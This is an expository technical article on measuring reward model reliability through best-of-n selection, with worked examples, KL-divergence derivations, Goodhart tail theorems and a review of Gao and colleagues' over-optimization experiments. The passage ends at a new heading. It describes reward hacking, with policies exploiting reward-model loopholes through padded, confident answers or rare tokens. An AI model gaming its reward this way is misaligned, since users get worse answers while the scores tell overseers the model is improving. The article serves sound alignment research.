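# Measuring reward model reliability by the oracle quality of top-ranked responses, and why best-of-n selection exposes reward errors

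## What a reward model's reliability is and how an oracle can check it

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score that predicts how much people would like the response. Developers of language models use it when people cannot rate every response. Most reward models are pretrained language models in which the last layer, which predicts the next word, is replaced with one that outputs the score.

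Here, a reward model is reliable if the responses it scores highest are good. To check this, a tester gives those responses to an oracle, a judge whose verdict is treated as the truth for the test. If the oracle rates them well above the average response, the reward model is reliable, but if it rates them no better than average, the model's high scores don't identify good responses.

### From pairwise preferences to a score

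The raw material is comparisons. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. This format is simple, but it may hide how strong the preference was, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. To turn such choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents as the canonical route. Each item i has a hidden strength p_i > 0, and the probability that a judge prefers i to j is

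P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

If we write each response's strength as p = e^r, the probability that response i beats response j is σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The network computes the score r, and training adjusts its weights to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. For one pair, this means lowering −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected). When two responses have equal scores, the model predicts that judges will split evenly. When the scores differ by 1, it predicts that 73% of judges will prefer the higher-scored response, and when they differ by 2, it predicts 88%.

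This formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 2.3 does not by itself show whether a response is good. The scores rank the responses, and an outside judge has to assess how good that ranking is.

Developers use the finished reward model in two ways, both of which *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) treats as standard when it tests reward models. The simpler one is to sample several responses from a language model and keep the one with the highest score. The other is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fine-tune a language model on example answers, train a reward model on comparisons of that model's responses, and then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring responses more often. The language model being adjusted is called the policy, and the usual algorithm for this last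 step is proximal policy optimization (PPO). In production, developers usually repeat the cycle and keep updating the preference data and the reward models, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

### Why the score is only a proxy

Developers want to maximise human preference itself, which *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) describes as complicated and generally inaccessible. They use the reward model as a substitute, but it can diverge from human preference in several ways. The comparisons used to train it cover a limited range of responses, and outside that range it extrapolates. *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes to this what it calls loopholes, which are inputs that receive a high reward although people would not prefer them. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, a policy that has found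 a loophole typically gives long, confident answers that score well without helping more, or repeats rare tokens that happen to trigger an artefact of the reward model's training.

How much harm such an error does depends on where it falls in the ranking. Both uses of a reward model select for high scores, so a bad response with an undeservedly high score gets picked, while putting two mediocre responses in the wrong order changes almost nothing. With enough selection, the oracle's rating of the chosen responses can fall while the proxy score keeps rising. This is called over-optimization.

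### Four kinds of oracle

A test needs a judge other than the reward model, and experimenters have used four.

- People stand in for the users whom the language model is meant to serve. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, took 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on the public comparison site Chatbot Arena.
- A strong language model stands in for human graders who would cost too much. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 grade each response from 1 to 10 and averaged ten such grades.
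- A larger reward model stands in for the human annotators in a simulated world. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a model of 6 billion parameters play this part and also had it label the comparisons from which the smaller proxies learned, which makes it a gold reward model.
- An automatic check stands in for correctness, with a known answer or a set of unit tests. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, checked answers to the school mathematics problems of the GSM8K benchmark in this way.

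None of these fully captures human preference. Frick and colleagues have to assume that expert humans would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. Even real votes may miss what developers care about, a problem that OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* acknowledges but sets aside. A later section covers how much an oracle's own errors distort a test. The definitions that follow treat the oracle's judgments as correct.

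### Best-of-n and the top fraction

The reference policy is the language model that generates the responses, so it determines which kinds of responses the test examines. Chen and colleagues say it should be competent, so that the test does not focus on poor responses nobody would use, and should produce diverse output. They suggest that someone who plans to train a particular model use the version from before that training as the reference policy.

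Best-of-n samples n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Suppose the reference policy writes eight responses to a question about removing a wine stain from a wool jumper, and both the reward model and the oracle score them. The numbers are invented.

| Response | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −1.1 | −1.9 |
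| Oracle's score (1 to 10) | 5 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Response A is long and confident in tone, but it contains only one usable step and the rest is padding. Best-of-8 picks A, which has an oracle score of 5. The mean oracle score over all eight responses is also 5, so selecting with the reward model does no better than the average random draw. Yet the reward model looks decent on pairwise accuracy, the usual measure. Of the 25 pairs in which the oracle scores differ, it ranks 21 in the same order as the oracle, an accuracy of 84%.

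The same table can be used to calculate best-of-n means for smaller values of n. There are 70 ways to choose four responses out of eight. A ranks highest in all 35 that contain it, B in 20, C in 10, D in 4 and E in 1. Weighting the oracle's scores by these counts gives a best-of-4 mean of 448/70 = 6.4. The best-of-2 mean is about 5.96. Experimenters also estimate best-of-n this way in practice, since counting subsets lets them reuse one pool of scored responses for every n.

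The other way to look at the top of the ranking is the top-η mean, T(η), which is the mean oracle score of the fraction η of responses that the reward model ranks highest. In the example, T(1/4) is 7, the average for A and B, and T(1/2) is 6.5, the average for A to D. Both are much higher than the oracle score of A, the top-ranked response, because B's high score offsets A's low one.

With a large pool, both quantities follow from a single curve g(u), the mean oracle score of responses at rank u. A response's rank u, between 0 and 1, is the share of the reference policy's responses that the reward model scores lower. For a perfect reward model, g rises all the way to u = 1. A dip near u = 1 means that the reward model overrates some of the responses it ranks highest.

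One random response has a rank spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1. The best of n has rank at most u only if all n samples do, which happens with probability uⁿ. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, build their derivation on this fact. Differentiating uⁿ gives the density n u^(n−1), the same weight that Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, attach to each response of the reference policy. Hence

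best-of-n mean = ∫ n u^(n−1) g(u) du, from 0 to 1,

T(η) = (1/η) ∫ g(u) du, from 1−η to 1.

The two measures put different weights on the same curve. T(1/4) gives weight 4 to every rank in the top quarter and none to the rest. Best-of-4 also gives weight 4 at the very top, but the weight falls off smoothly and is still 0.5 at the median, and the winner comes from outside the top quarter in about 32% of cases (0.75⁴). As n grows, the weight concentrates at the very top of the ranking, so the best-of-n mean depends on g in a region where a test has few responses. The RETA metric of Chen and colleagues, covered in its own section below, divides the top-η mean by the oracle's mean over all responses to the prompt, then averages over prompts.

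### How hard each rule selects

Best-of-4 and best-of-1,000 both keep a single response, but best-of-1,000 departs much further from what the reference policy would ordinarily write. The standard measure of this departure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over responses drawn from the distribution of selected responses, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each response is there than under the reference policy. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a divergence of zero means that selection has not changed the distribution.

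A uniform draw from the top fraction η makes every response in that fraction 1/η times as probable. The logarithm of this ratio is therefore always log(1/η), and so is its average, the KL divergence. OpenAI states the general rule that sampling from a subset gives a KL divergence equal to the negative logarithm of the subset's probability.

For best-of-n the ratio is n u^(n−1), whose logarithm is log n + (n−1) log u. The average of log u over winning responses is −1/n, so the selection pressure is log n − (n−1)/n.

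| n, or 1/η | Best-of-n (nats) | Draw from the top η (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.39 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.77 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 4.16 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 5.55 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 6.91 |

A draw from the top quarter thus applies about as much selection pressure as best-of-10, which is fairly weak. Pressure grows only with the logarithm of n, so strong selection requires many samples. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses 405 samples per prompt to reach 5 nats, and Gao and colleagues used up to 60,000 to reach about 10.

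Beirami and colleagues showed that the best-of-n formula, which researchers long treated as an identity, is in general only an upper bound. Suppose a model answers 0 or 1 with equal probability and the reward favours 1. Even if the selected answer is always 1, the divergence is only log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula overestimates the divergence because samples repeat, and a second copy of the best answer adds nothing. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that the formula is exact when different responses have different rewards and the rewards follow a continuous, strictly increasing distribution, without ties or gaps. The formula can be badly wrong for multiple-choice answers, but its error is tiny for long free-form text. If no single response has a probability above one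 in a billion, the bound of Beirami and colleagues limits the error to 0.002 nats at n = 1,000.

### Why test by selection and not by training

Frick and colleagues call the language model's performance after RLHF the ultimate test of a reward model, which seems right, since most reward models are built to improve that performance. They also call the test prohibitively expensive, because each candidate reward model requires its own training run and evaluation. When reward models are tested by selection instead, the oracle scores one pool of responses once, and any number of reward models can then rank that pool without further oracle labels.

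Besides cost, Chen and colleagues raise two other objections to judging a reward model by the policy it trains. First, a single run is weak evidence, because its outcome may not carry over to a policy with a different architecture. Second, training usually includes a safeguard, the KL penalty, that hides the reward model's faults. The policy maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. When β is large, the policy stays close to the reference policy, where even a poor reward model does little damage, so the result depends as much on β as on the reward model. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty acted much like stopping training early, which fits this account, though they warn that the finding may depend on their settings.

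Best-of-n has no such penalty to tune, and it optimises the reward almost as well as any policy can at the same KL divergence from the reference policy. Gui and colleagues measured how often a new response scores higher on the reward being maximised than a response from the reference policy. Best-of-n's win rate was always less than one percentage point below that of the best possible policy at the same KL divergence.

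Best-of-n selection stays close to the reference policy because it makes any given response at most n times as probable as before, a limit that *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses in its proofs. A response that the reference policy writes once in a trillion samples will therefore not appear in a best-of-1,000 test, however highly the reward model would score it. Reinforcement learning can reach such a response because each update starts from the already changed policy. KL divergence from the reference policy also grows so differently under the two methods that Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare them.

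*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares reward models on 500 held-out prompts, using a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the oracle. Three of the models, including a standard Bradley-Terry model, did about equally well under best-of-n. When each was used as the reward in PPO training, the two other than the standard Bradley-Terry model quickly led to worse responses. Passing a best-of-n test therefore doesn't show that a reward model will stay reliable through a long training run, though failing one is strong evidence against the model, at least for prompts and responses like those tested.

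## A constructed case: one response in a hundred fools the reward model

The wine-stain example had only eight responses. An invented distribution of responses makes it possible to calculate the same failure, decent pairwise accuracy but poor selection, for every n. Here, quality means the oracle's score. Across the reference policy's ordinary responses to a prompt, quality has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and so does the reward model's score. The two are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.6, so the score is a weighted sum,

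score = 0.6 × quality + 0.8 × error,

where the error is a standard normal variable independent of quality.

### Without faults, quality lags behind the score

Responses with score s have a mean quality of 0.6s. The expected score of the best-of-n response is M_n, the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, so its mean quality is 0.6M_n. M_n is 1.54 for n = 10 and 2.51 for n = 100, which gives mean qualities of 0.92 and 1.50. Mean quality keeps rising with n because M_n grows roughly as √(2 log n). But the gap between expected score and mean quality also widens, from 0.62 at n = 10 to 1.00 at n = 100 and 1.30 at n = 1,000.

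This widening gap is the winner's curse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) explains it with auctions, where the highest of many bids usually overestimates what the item is worth, so the winner overpays. A response wins a best-of-n draw partly because it is good and partly because the reward model overrates it. In the example, overrating counts for more: the winner of ten is on average 0.92 standard deviations above the mean in quality but 1.23 above it in error, and for the winner of a hundred the figures are 1.50 and 2.01. The errors average zero before selection, so the bias comes from picking the maximum and not from a general tendency to overrate.

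Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, derive the same behaviour in a more general setting. They treat a response as a list of numerical features with a joint normal distribution centred on zero. The true reward is a weighted sum of a few of these features. The learned reward has the right weights on those few, but it also puts weight on features that have nothing to do with quality. The best that any selection rule can achieve with n samples is then M_n times the standard deviation of the true reward, and best-of-n achieves a fixed fraction of that,

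1/√(1 + v),

where v is the variance of the irrelevant part of the learned reward divided by the variance of the true reward. (The proof takes the two parts to be uncorrelated.) With v = 16/9 the fraction is 0.6, as in the example. Because the fraction doesn't depend on n, a poor reward model in this setting wastes a constant share of the possible gain, but extra samples never make the chosen response worse.

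In the same paper's experiments, accuracy on GSM8K does fall, from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5% at n = 512. The linear-Gaussian model can't produce this drop, so it must leave something out.

### With 1% of faulty responses, quality falls

Now suppose one response in a hundred is faulty. Its quality is −1, but the reward model scores it above every ordinary response. The other 99% are unchanged.

Best-of-n picks a faulty response whenever the sample contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. Otherwise it picks the best of n ordinary responses. Mean quality is therefore

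0.99ⁿ × 0.6 M_n − (1 − 0.99ⁿ).

| n | Mean quality without faults | Chance of a faulty winner | Mean quality with 1% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.0% | −0.01 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 2.0% | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 3.9% | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 9.6% | 0.74 |
| 14 | 1.02 | 13.1% | 0.76 |
| 30 | 1.23 | 26.0% | 0.65 |
| 50 | 1.35 | 39.5% | 0.42 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 63.4% | −0.08 |
| 1,000 | 1.94 | over 99.9% | −1.00 |

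Up to n = 14, each extra sample improves the best ordinary response enough to outweigh the added risk of drawing a response that fools the reward model. After that, the added risk outweighs the improvement, and from about n = 92 best-of-n does worse than a single random draw.

Over-optimization is the part of the curve beyond the peak. Khalaf and colleagues call it inference-time reward hacking and define it by a threshold of selection strength beyond which the true reward is always lower than at the threshold. Here the threshold is n = 14, or 1.7 nats. The version without faults has no such threshold, however wide the gap between score and quality becomes, so a reward model can overestimate the quality of the responses it ranks highest at every n and still be safe to select with.

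The faulty responses barely lower pairwise accuracy. For jointly normal variables with correlation ρ, accuracy is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, or 70.5% for ρ = 0.6. With the faulty responses added, 98% of pairs still contain only ordinary responses. Nearly all of the other 2% pair a faulty response with an ordinary one, and the reward model always ranks the faulty one higher. This ranking is correct only when the ordinary response's oracle quality is below −1, which happens 16% of the time. Overall accuracy falls to 69.4%.

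| Measure | Without faults | With 1% faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 70.5% | 69.4% |
| Mean quality of all responses | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Top-quarter mean, T(1/4) | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Best-of-10 mean | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Best-of-64 mean | 1.41 | 0.26 |
| Best-of-100 mean | 1.50 | −0.08 |
| Top-1/64 mean, T(1/64) | 1.51 | −0.02 |

Accuracy averages over all pairs, and 1% of responses can affect only about 2% of pairs. Best-of-100 selects one of those responses in 63% of cases. A reward model with no faults but a slightly weaker correlation of 0.57 would also have an accuracy of 69.4%, and its best-of-100 responses would have a mean quality of 1.44. An accuracy benchmark would give both reward models the same score. Chen and colleagues argue in general terms that accuracy does not necessarily reflect reliability, and in this example the best-of-100 responses of two equally accurate models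 differ by about one and a half standard deviations of quality.

Measuring the top of the ranking helps only if the tester examines a small enough fraction of the responses. Faulty responses make up 4% of the top quarter, where they lower the mean by only 0.06, but they make up 64% of the top 1/64. As η shrinks from one quarter to about 8%, the top-η mean rises to 0.88, then falls sharply as η shrinks further.

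### Rare faults need large samples to show up

If faulty responses were ten times rarer, one in a thousand, mean quality would peak near n = 90 at about 1.27, and a tester who stopped at n = 64 would see it still rising. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives a general bound. Take two reward models whose curves g(u) differ only in the top fraction δ of the ranking. If quality lies within a fixed range, their best-of-n means differ by at most the width of that range times 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ, which is also the formula for the chance of a faulty winner above. For small δ this is roughly nδ, so a fault in the top fraction δ barely changes the mean until n approaches 1/δ. No pool of responses can therefore rule out a fall in mean quality at values of n larger than the pool.

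*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a smaller example of the same kind. A language model has three possible outputs with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2% and true acceptabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward combines acceptability with a spurious score. It ranks the rare output first, although that output is the worst, and orders the two common ones correctly. The paper uses the example to show how RLHF shifts probability onto the rare output. Best-of-n selection does the same with these numbers. Mean acceptability is 0.74 for a random draw, 0.84 for best-of-4 and 0.47 for best-of-100.

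All these curves rise to one peak and then fall. Other best-of-n curves can turn more than once, although Khalaf and colleagues state as a theorem that this is impossible for any bounded, non-negative true reward. Suppose quality is 0 in the lower half of the reward model's ranking, 1 from there up to the top 1%, and 0 within the top 1% except for the top 0.001%, where it is 1 again. The best-of-n mean is then 0.92 at n = 7, 0.01 at n = 1,000 and almost exactly 1 at n = 1,000,000. Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that the best-of-n curve never has more turning points than g(u). So if g(u) has a single peak, a tester who knew the best-of-n curve exactly could stop at the first n where quality fails to improve.

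### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed error

The reward model in the example fails on a distinct group of responses. If its errors instead vary continuously, whether quality lags or falls depends partly on how often very large errors occur. Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability that an error exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. Normal errors are light-tailed, but errors that follow Student's t distribution are heavy-tailed because this probability shrinks only as a power of x.

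Suppose half of the responses are correct (quality 1), half are wrong (quality 0), and the score is quality plus an independent error. For each of three error distributions, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a response with a given score is correct. The distributions are a standard normal, a Laplace distribution (whose density falls as e^(−|x|)), and a t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

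| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 86% | 73% | 76% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

With normal error, a wrong response needs an error of 10 to score 10, while a correct one needs only 9. Errors of 10 are thousands of times rarer than errors of 9, so an extreme score is strong evidence of quality. With Laplace error, an error one unit larger is always e times rarer, so the evidence stops improving as scores rise. With Student's t error, an error of 100 is almost as likely as one of 99, so a very high score is almost no evidence of quality, and selecting for it amounts to drawing at random.

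*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for a much wider class of distributions. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper defines the proxy reward as true utility V plus error X and keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold t. With a single prompt, this is the same as keeping the top fraction η, so the theorems describe the top-η mean as η goes to zero.

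The theorem about failure says that the mean utility of the selected responses returns to the mean utility of all responses as t grows. It assumes the following:

- X and V are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed. When the sum of two independent errors is very large, it is almost always because one of them is.
- The tail of V is clearly lighter than that of X. For some p > 1, t^p times the probability that V exceeds t, divided by the probability that X exceeds t, goes to zero.

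The companion theorem covers light tails. It again requires X and V to be independent and V to have a finite mean. It also requires that V have no upper limit and that, as t grows, the probability that X exceeds t + 1 become negligible compared with the probability that X exceeds t. The mean utility of the selected responses then grows without bound. The normal example without faults satisfies these conditions.

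Both theorems concern a limit, and at practical values of n the heavy-tailed case may look harmless. Gui, Shao and colleagues simulated best-of-n with up to 512 samples, quality uniformly distributed over a bounded range, and six correlations between score and quality. With t-distributed errors of 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, quality began to fall within 512 samples at every correlation, though the fall was later and gentler when the correlation was higher. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality kept rising up to 512 samples, although in theory it must eventually return to the average.

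The tail of the quality distribution matters as well as the tail of the error distribution. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), which summarises earlier results, reports that optimization stays useful when quality has the heavier tail, but becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail grows heavier in comparison.

Heavy tails are a bigger problem for training than for best-of-n. Kwa and colleagues show that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high mean reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. To construct one, they raise the probability of rewards above t to c/t. Those rare responses alone contribute at least c to the mean, while the KL divergence goes to zero as t grows. Such policies may be no better than the reference policy, so a KL penalty does not guarantee quality. The theorem does not show that training finds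 these policies, and Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on the training dynamics.

Best-of-n can't concentrate on such extremes because it can raise a response's probability at most n-fold. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) bound its expected proxy score. If the chance of a score beyond t falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to constants, the expected maximum of n scores grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ). This is √(log n) for normal tails (θ = 2) and (log n)² for θ = 1/2. But a bound on the proxy score doesn't guarantee better quality. Errors whose tails follow exp(−t^θ) with θ below 1 are subexponential. If they are independent of quality and quality has a light enough tail, the average quality of best-of-n's pick still approaches that of a random draw as n grows.

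### When the error depends on quality

Whether the error is independent of utility matters as much as how heavy its tail is. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility, yet selection doesn't raise utility indefinitely. Utility is standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when utility lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Almost every response with an extreme proxy reward then comes from the middle band, because a large error is far more common than an equally large utility. Kwa and colleagues put the limiting utility at 0, but it is actually 1, because within the band a higher utility still makes it easier to pass the threshold. Their conclusion that utility stops rising at a finite level still holds.

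Selection does harm if the reward model is most erratic on bad responses. Suppose that half of the responses are good, with quality 1 and a normal error of standard deviation 1, and half are bad, with quality 0 and a normal error of standard deviation 2. A response that scores 2 has a 67% chance of being good. That chance falls to 14% at a score of 4 and 1.5% at a score of 5. Bad responses get nearly all the extremely high scores because their errors are more spread out, and a fixed difference in quality can't make up for that.

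Gui, Shao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the reward model's error is normally distributed and its spread is greatest at one level of quality, the quality of best-of-n responses converges to that level as n grows, even if that level is below average. In their simulations, quality began to fall within 512 samples in four of the six settings where the spread was largest for bad responses. In the worst case, it ended below the quality expected from choosing a response at random. In one of the settings where quality fell, the reward model had a ranking accuracy of 83%, higher than in the constructed example.

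The 1% of faulty responses do damage for the same reason. Their errors need not be heavy-tailed, because a finite bonus is enough to put them at the top. Mean quality falls to −1 because only bad responses get the bonus. If the faulty responses were of average quality instead, and the reward model ranked them randomly among themselves, best-of-100 would still have a mean quality of 0.55. With more samples, the mean would fall towards the average of 0, but not below it.

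To test which of these conditions holds for real reward models, Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 responses from the language model Llama 7B-chat. The scores were roughly normal. Results for sequences of random tokens were less clear, with a hint of a heavier tail. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards, but the ones they found were so improbable under Llama that a policy would gain almost nothing by using them. They conclude that the reward is probably light-tailed, and suggest that the over-optimization measured by Gao and colleagues comes from errors that depend on quality. They do not rule out that Gao's reward models had heavy-tailed errors, or that a better search would find heavy tails in open reward models.

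Detecting the fault requires an oracle to judge the top-ranked responses, though, because scores alone can't reveal it. In the constructed case, the faulty responses could have exactly the scores that fill the top 1% of a bell curve, and the overall distribution would look normal. Gui, Shao and colleagues found something similar in real data, where a statistic based only on the spread of high scores was worse than guessing at predicting where a cap on n would help.

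The real data also limit how widely the lesson about accuracy applies. Gui, Shao and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. The top eighth of the ranking was worse than the average response in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all on one set of programming problems. Ordinary ranking accuracy was about as good as their measure of the top of the ranking at predicting where a cap on n would help. One likely reason is that three of the six reward models ranked programs badly throughout, which accuracy detects, and so did harm from the second sample onwards. Only one of the six showed a clear rise in quality followed by a fall as n grew. But pools of 32 responses reveal little about rarer faults. If one response in a thousand were faulty, best-of-32 would pick a faulty one for only about 3% of prompts.

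## Proxy reward against a gold reward model: the experiments of 2022 and 2026

Researchers used best-of-n before anyone had closely measured where it fails. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation models on human feedback in 2020, and later papers cite their work for both best-of-n and the formula for its KL divergence. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 to answer questions using a web search engine, and trained reward models on about 16,000 human comparisons of answers. When the largest version generated 64 answers, people preferred the one the reward model scored highest to an unselected answer from the same version 68% of the time. With PPO training against the reward model and no selection, the figure was only 58%. Part of the difference may come from the extra searching, since 64 attempts visit many more websites than one.

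Human raters confirmed that selection helped at n = 64. But the main evaluations used n = 4, 16 and 64, each with a different model size, so they don't show how human ratings change as n grows, or at what n further selection starts to do harm.

### A gold model in place of people

Tracing a curve with human judges is expensive. Distinguishing a 51% preference rate from an even split at two standard errors takes about 10,000 votes, and each reward model's curve needs many such points. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human judges with a gold reward model. Their experiment had four steps.

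1. The reference policy, a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters that had learned from human demonstrations, wrote pairs of responses to a broad range of prompts.
2. The gold model, with 6 billion parameters, scored both responses in each pair. The one with the higher score always counted as preferred, however small the difference.
3. Each proxy trained on 90,000 of these comparisons. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Two smaller ones barely beat chance, and Gao and colleagues left them out.
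4. For each prompt, the proxy picked the best of n responses and the gold model scored the pick.

They shifted and rescaled the gold scores so that the reference policy's mean was 0 and the variance was 1. They estimated the mean at each n with the subset-counting estimator from *WebGPT*.

They chose a formula for the gold score after seeing data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula's fit between 6 and 10 nats is therefore a successful prediction, which is much stronger evidence than a good fit to data they already had.

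### The fitted curve and its peak

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. Gao and colleagues use the square root because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. For best-of-n, the mean gold score follows

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The first term, αd, is the gain from selection, and the second, βd², is the harm, which grows faster.

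The constructed case in the previous section helps explain the first term. Without faulty responses, the mean quality of the best-of-n response was 0.6M_n. Dividing this by d gives 0.78 at n = 10 and 0.80 at n = 1,000, so quality grows almost in proportion to d. That reward model would have an α of about 0.8 and a β close to zero.

The gold score peaks where its derivative, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/2β, where the score is α²/4β. (A figure caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The gold score falls back to the reference policy's average at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

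With α = 0.8 from the constructed case and an invented β of 0.2, the peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats, which best-of-n reaches at about n = 147. The peak's height is 0.8. Halving β to 0.1 doubles the height to 1.6 and moves the peak to 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples per prompt.

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold score, β = 0.2 | Gold score, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
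| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 0.80 | 1.16 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 | 1.35 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 | 1.53 |

A modest improvement in the reward model can thus push the peak beyond any n that a tester could afford.

The formula also implies that a developer can choose n roughly. If d differs from its best value by a fraction x, the gold score is lower than the peak by a fraction x². With β = 0.2, every n from about 29 to about 1,080 gives at least 95% of the peak score. Since every sample takes computing time, the lower end of that range is the better choice.

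The formula can't hold for every d, because it allows the gold score to fall without limit, whereas a real gold model gives a finite set of possible responses some lowest score. Quality also levelled off in the constructed case, at −1. Gao and colleagues checked the formula only up to about 10 nats.

### Why the gold score falls

Gao and colleagues attribute the two constants to different kinds of error. The proxy's score grows roughly in proportion to d, and faster than the gold score. They attribute the difference between its slope and α to the winner's curse. The winner's curse alone doesn't make quality fall when errors are normal, as in the constructed case without faults, and Gao and colleagues derive the same result for tightly bounded errors. The gold score did fall in the experiment, so there must be another cause, possibly heavy-tailed errors.

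They expect that most of β comes from responses unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it stops helping. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately. A misleading response can differ from the training data only in the sense that it was rare there, because the training pairs and the best-of-n candidates both came from the reference policy.

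### Model size, data and the choice of policy

As the proxies grew, β fell smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the parameter count, and α also changed smoothly. Researchers can therefore predict the peak for an untested proxy size from the sizes tested.

Training on more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimization, but α and β didn't follow a clean trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance. At 2,000, the average validation loss (the error on held-out comparisons) was 0.686, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times lowered the loss only to 0.684 and didn't change the gold score, while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655.

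Gao and colleagues also suspected, and found weak evidence, that two proxies with the same validation loss would hold up equally well under selection, whatever their size and training data. In the constructed case, two reward models with equal pairwise accuracy differed greatly at n = 100. Both results can hold, because the proxies all had the same architecture and learned from the same gold labels, so they probably made similar kinds of mistakes, while reward models from different developers might not.

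Gao and colleagues compared reference policies of only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started from better responses and gained less from selection, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same too. This is surprising because a more capable policy might be expected to exploit the proxy's weaknesses sooner.

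A different formula, R(d) = d(α − β log d), fitted PPO training better. The gold score both rose and fell more slowly with KL divergence than it did with best-of-n. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, though PPO reached a somewhat higher peak.

### How the peak depends on the number of comparisons

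The earlier experiment gave no formula for the effect of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how high the peak of the best-of-n curve rises as the number of comparisons M grows, and how hard a developer should select for a given M.

Their gold model was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A fixed reference policy generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 training prompts from a public collection of user questions. The researchers divided each prompt's responses into 300 pairs, which gave 300,000 comparisons in total. They trained separate proxies on datasets ranging from 600 comparisons to all 300,000.

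To test a proxy, they generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. They calculated the gold score of the best-of-n response for n up to 8,192 (a KL divergence of about 8 nats) and recorded the highest point of the curve.

### A limit on what M comparisons can achieve

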